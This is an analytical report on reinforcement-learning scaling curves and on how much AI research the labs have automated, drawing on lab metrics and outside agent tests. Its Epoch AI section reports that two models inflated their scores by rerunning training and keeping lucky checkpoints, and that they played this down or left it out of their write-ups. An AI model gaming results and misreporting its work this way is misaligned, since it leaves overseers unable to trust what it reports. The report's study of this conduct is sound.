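Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They held back another 1,000 problems from the same collection as a test. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times, and they plotted its average success rate as one point. They fitted the S-curve from the first section to these points, where A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at half of the total gain, and B is the steepness. When B is 1.92, the value for their standard run, reaching 90% of the gain takes about ten times as much compute as reaching 10%.

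The researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within 1.5 points of each other, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

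The table follows the curve for the longest run. It uses the fitted values of A (64.5%), B (1.70) and C_mid (10,909 GPU-hours), but the starting score of 25% is invented.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Success rate | Points gained from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 28.0% | |
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 54.1% | 10.8 |
| 40,000 | 60.6% | 6.5 |
| 80,000 | 63.2% | 2.6 |
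| 160,000 | 64.1% | 0.9 |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, the curve is almost straight. A researcher who stopped at 20,000 and extended the line would predict about 85% at 160,000 GPU-hours, but the curve gives 64%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 18 points, going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 20, and going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 adds less than one.

The successful predictions are less impressive than they first appear, because little of the gain was left to predict. On the fitted curve, the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours. Scout and the standard runs had made about 90% of theirs when the predictions began. The predictions also depend on the formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same first half of the longest run, it gave a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the earliest data lowered this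 to 74%. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to data from late in the run. Finally, the predictions work only for training methods that remain stable. DeepSeek's method, as Khatri and colleagues reproduced it, broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers reached the length limit.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run but very few by the standards of the leading companies. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, which supply that many GPU-hours in half an hour. Three weeks of RL on such a cluster would use about a thousand times as many. It is much harder to know whether a fitted ceiling still holds after a thousandfold increase in compute than after a doubling.

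### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a baseline close to DeepSeek's method and changed one part at a time. Several changes raised the ceiling. In the baseline, the software that wrote the answers and the software that trained on them gave slightly different probabilities for the same word. Calculating the last layer of the network more precisely corrected this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Newer formulas for turning rewards into changes to the model also raised it by a large margin. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time helped too.

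Other changes mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. For example, different ways of rescaling the rewards made little difference to the ceiling itself. Sending each updated model straight to the chips that generate answers saved a lot of idle time. The paper's main text reports similar ceilings with and without this change, though an appendix reports that it also changes the ceiling.

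The researchers combined the best choices into one method, ScaleRL, and then undid them one at a time. This time, the ceilings stayed within about 2 points of each other. Even the precision fix, which had added nine points to the baseline, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout. This may explain why *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* lists precision and the reward formula among the choices that affect speed rather than the ceiling. That is roughly true of ScaleRL but not of the baseline. A low ceiling may often come from a fault in the training method that any of several changes can fix.

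Once the method was sound, the changes that still raised the ceiling were mostly ones that used more compute.

| Version of ScaleRL | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to make half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers per step instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

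Longer answers and larger batches each added 3.5 points but took more than four times as much compute to get halfway. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute, but it needed more compute to pretrain.

Better pretraining generally seems to improve the results of RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used RL to train them on chess puzzles. Models that were better at predicting human moves before RL scored higher afterwards, and models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. If the pattern also holds for the largest models, a new generation of pretrained models would restart the gains from RL, but would require a larger pretraining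 run.

However, model size has diminishing returns of its own. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that the error rate L fell as a power of compute:

log L = −k × log C + constant, where k = k_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

N is the number of parameters, and k measures how quickly the model learns. k is half its maximum when N equals N₀. Adding parameters helped noticeably less beyond 32 billion. The formula's only ceiling is a perfect score, so it has the same weakness as the power law that Khatri and colleagues rejected.

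Some of the flattening may also have occurred because Khatri and colleagues scaled up compute by repeating the same problems, until the model had little left to learn from them. Tan and colleagues found that a model could see each problem up to 25 times without doing noticeably worse, while 100 repetitions made it worse on new problems. That would ease the shortage of problems that worried Epoch AI. If the finding holds at that scale, a run a thousand times larger than R1-Zero's would need about 13 million different problems with 25 passes, instead of 200 million.

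Research on models, methods and problems can therefore extend the gains from RL, whether people or AI systems do it. But this research needs compute for experiments as well as ideas. ScaleRL combines existing methods, and Khatri and colleagues found the combination by running comparisons that each took thousands of GPU-hours.

### A straight line or a plateau

Cheng and colleagues argue that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at a point most researchers can't afford to reach. For shorter runs, they consider a log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Ord read the same kind of straight line off OpenAI's charts. A log-linear law has no ceiling and would eventually predict scores above 100%, so it can describe only part of a run.

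To compare the two laws, the researchers trained one version of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 48,000 math problems and a second version on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The table shows the log-linear slopes, converted to points per tenfold increase in compute, beside the ceilings from the S-curve.

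| Test | Points per tenfold increase: maths only | Maths and code | Fitted ceiling: maths only | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 6 | 7 | 100% | 90% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13 | 22 | 36% | 47% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 3 | 4 | 100% | 49% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 11 | 13 | 69% | 76% |

The slopes for AIME fall on either side of the 16 points or so that Ord read from OpenAI's charts.

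Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were almost indistinguishable. After that, the maths-only run stayed close to the straight line, but the run with added code bent towards a plateau, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Neither law was the better fit for both runs. The run with added code also began to bend after only a few thousand GPU-hours, which is some evidence against the claim that plateaus come late.

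The fits were weaker for coding and planning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, both laws scored above 0.99 for the average of all the tests, but only about 0.85 to 0.88 on the coding test and 0.85 to 0.93 on planning. Their predictions beyond step 200 were also less reliable on those tests. For the run that included code, the fitted coding ceiling is 48.5% if compute is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% if it is measured in training steps. The model had gone from 29.4% to 36.7% by step 200, so it had made either 38% or 85% of its predicted total gain, depending on an arbitrary choice of unit. This uncertainty matters more than uncertainty about mathematics, because AI systems are likely to take over coding before the rest of AI research.

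Khatri and colleagues got cleaner results for code, using test problems much like the training problems. When they trained one model on both code and mathematics, it approached its ceiling more gradually in code. Reaching 90% of the total gain took about 7.5 times as much compute as reaching half of it in code, and about 3 times as much in mathematics. If that is typical, gains in coding should shrink gradually rather than stop suddenly.

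A little evidence comes from leading developers' own models. When Meta announced Muse Spark in April 2026, it reported that performance on the training problems rose linearly as the number of RL steps grew exponentially, and that performance on unseen problems improved smoothly. OpenAI's charts for o1 were also roughly straight over a hundredfold increase in compute, while the curves of Khatri and colleagues make most of their climb within about a tenfold increase. Larger models and a much wider range of problems could spread the climb over more compute. The companies may also have chosen to publish the part of the curve that looked best.

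No general theory requires RL to follow either law, and the derivation by Cheng and colleagues holds for only part of a run. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found predictable gains in two video games but argued that scaling laws need not exist for every task.

### Tasks unlike the training problems

A model can keep improving on held-out problems without improving on other tests. In some of Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores on outside tests stopped rising while the held-out score still climbed. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved scores on new mathematics tests but barely helped with code or science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

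Cheng and colleagues found more mixed results. Training on math problems raised Qwen's coding score on LiveCodeBench from 29.4% to 35.3% but lowered its score on a test of using software tools from 30.9% to 22.7%. Google's Gemma 3, trained on the same problems, improved at tool use from 43.3% to 52.6% but got worse on one of the coding tests. In one failure, Qwen made the correct tool call, then invented further steps and repeated the call.

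A developer can respond by training on more kinds of task, as the leading companies seem to be doing. But AI research involves long sequences of actions with feedback along the way, and Khatri and colleagues leave training on such tasks to future studies. A ceiling measured on short mathematics problems is weak evidence of where the gains from that training would level off.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

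RL could raise a model's scores by making it answer correctly more often on problems it already solves occasionally, or by enabling it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If RL does only the first, pretraining sets the limit, and better RL methods can only bring the model closer to it.

To test whether RL teaches a model new skills, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes the dispute over this question. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL mostly strengthens reasoning the model already prefers, because the model before RL matches or beats the trained model when k is large. Yuan and colleagues argued the same year that RL combines existing skills into new ones.

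Cheng and colleagues found evidence for both views when they gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after mathematical training.

| Test | One attempt: before and after RL | 1,024 attempts: before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7%, 33.5% | 90.0%, 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0%, 24.0% | 76.7%, 83.3% |
| CodeContests (coding) | 19.7%, 25.8% | 63.1%, 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8%, 9.9% | 34.0%, 51.0% |

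The AIME changes in the last column come to two problems out of 30 in each direction, and most of those depend on one to three correct answers among 1,024, so they could easily be chance. The gain on BoxNet, a puzzle about moving boxes to their targets, is more substantial. Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts at one BoxNet problem before RL but succeeded in 749 afterwards. RL can also remove abilities. Qwen originally solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after training on mathematics and code it never did, because every program it wrote was too slow.

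The researchers also used another language model to sort Qwen's answers by strategy, with 16 answers per problem. After mathematical training, Qwen used an average of 2.7 strategies per problem, down from 3.2, but about 13% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers. A larger sample from the original model might have included those strategies. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves just by making rare strategies more common.

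The distinction matters less for automating research than one might expect from the dispute. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Such a low rate is useful only if a program can pick out the correct answer with little compute. When checking an idea takes an expensive experiment, nobody can test a thousand attempts, so a rise from under 0.3% to 73% is in practice a new ability.

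In the chess experiments, the researchers could see how likely the model was to choose each move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. As training continued, the models considered more alternatives at each point but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. These models were tiny, so larger ones may do better, but a similar weakness in planning would be a serious handicap in a long research project.

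## How much of AI research the laboratories say is automated

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI agents now do a large part of their research work, while people still direct it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, running code and using other software. How close the companies are to full automation depends on how many research tasks agents can do and how independently they do them.

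### The scales in use

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divided the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks. O*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American occupations. Epoch AI grouped its own tasks into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Its researchers judged how far current AI automates each task.

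| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy, but the work proceeds as before |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
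| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic uses these levels in its R&D Automation Index. OpenAI describes its goals in terms of human jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it reached that goal in September 2026. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher" that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

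The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by the human work that AI can replace. One milestone is an automated coder, which can take over an AI company's coding. The next main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the rest of the research.

Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* rates AI by how much it speeds up a company's research labour. A "3x AI" makes that labour go three times as fast. Research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because experiments still need the same chips. The highest level is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all work a person could do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost.

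These groups defined their terms separately, so the milestones line up only roughly.

| What AI can do | Level on Epoch AI's scale | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined research tasks of up to a few days, under direction | 3 or 4 on those tasks | OpenAI's research intern |
| All of a company's coding | 5 on coding, possibly lower elsewhere | AI Futures' automated coder |
| Most research, under supervision | 4 on most tasks | OpenAI's automated AI researcher |
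| All AI research, without people | 5 on every task | Full automation, AI Futures' superhuman AI researcher |
| Virtually all remote work, better than top experts | Beyond the scale | Greenblatt's expert-dominating AI |

The developments in the second and third rows could happen in either order. OpenAI could also meet its 2028 goal while people still supervise and correct the work, which would be one level short of full automation. Forecasters can therefore give dates years apart for an "automated researcher" even if they agree on how fast AI is improving.

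### What OpenAI measured

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

The figure measures how long agents run, which shows how heavily researchers use them but reveals little about how much the agents get done. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that it may sound like three additional researchers. But an agent might finish a day's human work in ten minutes, or spend a whole night on something nobody ends up using.

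OpenAI is willing to pay far more for this help than the $10 a day that Ord thought most consumers would accept. Its median researcher uses more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases of research. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring running experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens agents produced.

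Tokens are a poor measure of planning, though. A decision to drop a project may take one paragraph, while watching a training run for a week may take millions of tokens. Agents could therefore contribute a good deal to planning while spending only a tiny share of tokens on it. OpenAI says that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system, which is better evidence that agents don't contribute much to planning.

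Changes in how OpenAI's researchers get help provide some evidence that doesn't depend on counting tokens. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. Agents seem to have replaced a real, though fairly routine, part of some people's work.

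Researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown a lot. More chips would allow more experiments even without agents.

To measure how often agents succeed, OpenAI had an AI system classify researchers' sessions with them. It grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one human intervention. An intervention does not necessarily mean the agent was failing, since even level 4 allows a person to correct its course, but a typical task of this length still needed supervision.

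These success rates exclude sessions that the classifier could not classify as successes or failures. Open-ended research is probably overrepresented among those sessions, so the published rates may overstate how often agents succeed at research as a whole.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, this is the share of work at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj also reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

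By subtraction, about two thirds of the work was at level 3, where people still direct the AI closely. Much of that work may have been close to level 4, in which case a modest improvement could move a lot of it up at once. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months therefore doesn't show how much more capable Claude had become, or how quickly work will reach level 5.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A lenient rater could change the 26% considerably, because the line between close direction and supervision is partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI calls even its own ratings "quite subjective". Leniency is a weaker explanation for why no area was rated level 5, since a lenient rater would have given higher ratings.

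The company also counted about 30,000 agents working at any given time on its most-used internal platform. Like OpenAI's agent-workdays, this count measures use.

A more widely quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. It says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve this code.

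The same article notes that Anthropic did not say how much recent improvement came from AI's help and how much from more compute, more data and human-led research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, objected that Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction rather than a system improving itself. His description fits the 80% figure and most of the index, since people direct or supervise nearly all the work the index covers.

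The first detailed outside check came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that researchers used AI mostly as an assistant, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his summary, one of those conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

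This fits an index with most work at level 3, some at level 4 and none at level 5. But outsiders cannot check it in detail because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to achieve it. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI R&D as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The evidence from Anthropic may improve a little. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with evaluators embedded in its offices, and Anthropic's September post assigns such evaluators to monitor measures like the index.

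### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

In the earlier example of a project that was half coding, instant coding could only double the speed. More generally, if AI makes a fraction f of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the project still needs 1 − f of its original time, so

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In practice AI takes some time too. If it does its part s times faster than people did, the speed-up is

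speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

| Share of the work, f | AI's part is instantaneous | AI's part is 10 times faster | AI's part is 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 | 2.7 |

In the first column, going from 80% to 95% automation quadruples the speed-up, because the human part shrinks from a fifth of the original time to a twentieth. So the last few tasks to be automated can matter more than all the earlier ones. In the final column, the same change adds little, because AI's part now takes longer than the human part.

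None of Anthropic's three percentages measures f, so none of them can be used in this formula. They would give very different maximums, even though they all describe the same company within a few months of each other. The 26% would give 1.35, the 80% of merged code would give 5, and the 90% at level 3 or above would give 10.

The 80% is a share of code, but f in the formula is a share of the time that research took before AI helped. If engineers had spent 40% of their time writing code, and AI now wrote 80% of what they used to write, f would be 32% and the maximum speed-up 1.5. Someone also has to check the code, and if that took a quarter as long as writing it by hand, the maximum speed-up would fall to 1.3. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and that the company cites Amdahl's law to explain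 why.

The percentages also count work that nobody would have done without AI. For example, a team might write 100 small programs a month, and agents might add another 400, mostly for charts and extra tests that used to be too much trouble. AI then writes 80% of the team's programs, but the original 100 still take as long as before. The extra programs may be useful, but they do not make the team five times faster.

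The percentages can also understate AI's contribution. At level 3, AI doesn't lead the task but may still save hours of work, so Anthropic's speed-up could exceed 1.35. The formula also assumes the rest of the work stays the same, but researchers may reorganise it around what AI does well, for example by replacing one carefully planned experiment with fifty cheap ones. Epoch AI notes that automated research might not need some current tasks at all, such as writing memos for colleagues.

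In informal polls and interviews at Anthropic, staff using its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and individual gains do not translate into a speed-up for the whole company. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

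Calculating a usable value of f would require records of how researchers spent their time before agents arrived, as well as data on how long each kind of task takes now, including checking and waiting. In a similar caveat about its own figures, OpenAI says it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. It also thinks compute may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

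### Easily verified tasks and the rest

Which tasks will be left for humans depends largely on how easily an agent can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) describes a large gap in AI performance between software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and other tasks. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, Greenblatt estimated that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years, given good supporting software and a budget similar to the cost of human labour.

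That was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only about 4 times longer. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about six working weeks on easily verified software and four to six hours on ordinary company work. OpenAI's researchers often had to step in on tasks of roughly four to six hours.

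Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time on easily verified tasks that take people years or even decades, but 90% of the time only on those that take hours or days.

He attributes the gap to an agent's ability to find and fix its many mistakes when it can test its own work. It writes a set of tests, runs its program, fixes what fails and repeats this for as long as the budget lasts. Easy checking also helps developers train the model with RL.

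Some tasks offer only the second advantage, because the developer can check the answers during training but the agent can't check them on the job. Greenblatt thinks these tasks are much closer to the hard-to-check ones than to those agents can check themselves. If he is right, training on more problems with known answers won't by itself bring the long horizons to the rest of AI research.

He also tested this by giving agents two software projects that he estimated would take a person between 3 and 30 years, along with one or two hours' worth of written guidance. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. He then gave them an AI research task that was also easy to check but involved improving something experts had already optimised well, on which they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

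The second task shows that easy checking isn't enough when progress depends on ideas. The agents were poor at finding good ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. They mostly made small adjustments. The time estimates come from one researcher and a handful of projects he did not identify, but the difference between months and days is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

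Greenblatt adds that not much current AI R&D is clearly easy to verify. The tasks that are include writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification, building well-specified internal tools, and testing different prompts against a benchmark that costs little to run. Making a full-scale training run more efficient does not qualify, because confirming that a change works requires an expensive experiment. He is unsure whether building problems for RL qualifies, because flawed problems are hard to detect and it is unclear how much damage they do.

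Much of the remaining research depends on what he calls taste, the ability to make good decisions when the right one isn't obvious. An agent would need taste as good as the best researchers' to use expensive experiments as efficiently as they do, and he thought that was at least several years away at the current rate. He therefore expected very strong performance on easily verified tasks alone to speed up research moderately, after which companies would quickly hit another bottleneck.

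He was not very confident of this, and said it might be too cautious because, as he understands it, much of today's progress comes from fairly unexciting research that needs little originality. Very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed that research up a lot, and agents might become like such engineers with moderate improvement. People would still supply ideas and some of the judgement, but agents could work alone on tasks that would take a person months.

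One explanation he offers for the slow improvement in taste is that taste comes mainly from pretraining, or from RL in the specific field. He estimates that pretraining progresses perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, scaling up RL on mathematics and code would extend the work that agents already do well, but improving the judgement that people still supply would require better pretrained models or RL on research itself, where each reward may require an expensive experiment.

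## Tests in which AI agents had to do open-ended research

Greenblatt based his view that agents lack research taste on a handful of his own projects. In 2026, other researchers outside the AI companies gave agents whole research problems and judged the results. Their tests are small, but these researchers describe their methods in far more detail than the companies do when they report internal figures.

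### Shadow evaluations of two unpublished papers

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers acted as judges because they knew the subjects well. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike what it has seen before.

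For each paper, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question, six days, $3,000 of credit to run the model, further credit for GPUs, and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it.

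The authors gave the agent's personas paper a 2 and its data paper a 1. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents used hundreds of GPU-hours on real experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

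The agents went wrong when they interpreted their results. In the personas project, the agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having seen some positive results from the first method. In the data project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents tried their most ambitious idea first, so dropping ideas too quickly left them with the weakest ones.

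Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the same faults that the human experts later did. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although both had the means to and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

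Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, to check whether their own software had caused the earlier problems. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little for testing its best candidate at scale. It found a real-world dataset, which was an improvement, but it too made no new contribution.

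The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in their test. The sample was only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had worked on their questions for months. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed the second one towards a negative result. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The test leaves open how often agents would fail on other questions, though the two papers still don't look publishable.

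### Epoch AI's test with a recent training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by Owen and Bye of Epoch AI, describes InnovationEval, a test that asks agents to invent a training method. The test is scored numerically, so the result doesn't depend on graders' taste. It compares the gain from the agents' method with the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO is a post-training method, so agents that could invent others like it might extend the gains from RL themselves.

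GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Neither had seen SDPO. Epoch AI later tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and also gave Fable 5 the paper.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after adjustment |
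| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score, still below SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, then gave up on it |
| Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Still below SDPO |

The 35% overstates what Sol achieved. Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out gains from outside the task's scope, 15% remained. Even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to.

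Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that scored best by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its repeats from its write-up. A person would therefore have to check every claim.

Owen and Bye conclude from the last three rows that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. The case of Fable 5.1 suggests how this can be true even though agents managed all the engineering in the shadow evaluations. Fable 5.1 had the right idea and could write the code, but it abandoned the idea after several negative experiments, much as the agent in the data project had done. When a new method fails its first trial, a researcher has to judge whether the idea is wrong or only the settings are, and neither agent judged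 this well.

The test covers only one method, which had already succeeded. Many human projects fail, so a human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours and one attempt might also have fallen short of SDPO. Fable 5's result is harder to interpret because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what human researchers and agents achieve on the same problem over a longer period. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes.

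Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the originality of the idea behind each of the 77 records on a four-level scale, and none of the four reached the top two levels. One agent did find that the software had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from four records, since recent human records look similar and nobody has published how many agent attempts failed.

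The history of the contest also weakens the case that automation requires original ideas. Shallow and moderate improvements together made training about 21 times faster, while deeper ideas contributed a further factor of about 1.5. However, developers later used one of those deeper ideas, a new training algorithm called Muon, to train much larger models, and the speed gains within the contest don't include that benefit.

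METR then ran its own agents on the problem, starting from record 78. Using interviews and an AI model's estimates, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. At $3,000, a person and the agent with the highest horizon would each have made training about 1.2% faster, and any further money would buy more progress from the person.

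The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random variation and vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. According to METR, the agents led early and then stalled because they can find only some kinds of improvement and soon use them up, so running the same agent twice does not double the gain. Human progress is also less steady than the average cost suggests. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

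Agents do much better when they start further behind the best human result. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the starting method took 3,290 training steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap. This version of the contest allows changes only to the training algorithm and its settings, and Prime Intellect told the agents that a better method existed. Researchers at the frontier don't know whether a better method exists, so it is harder for them to decide when to stop looking.

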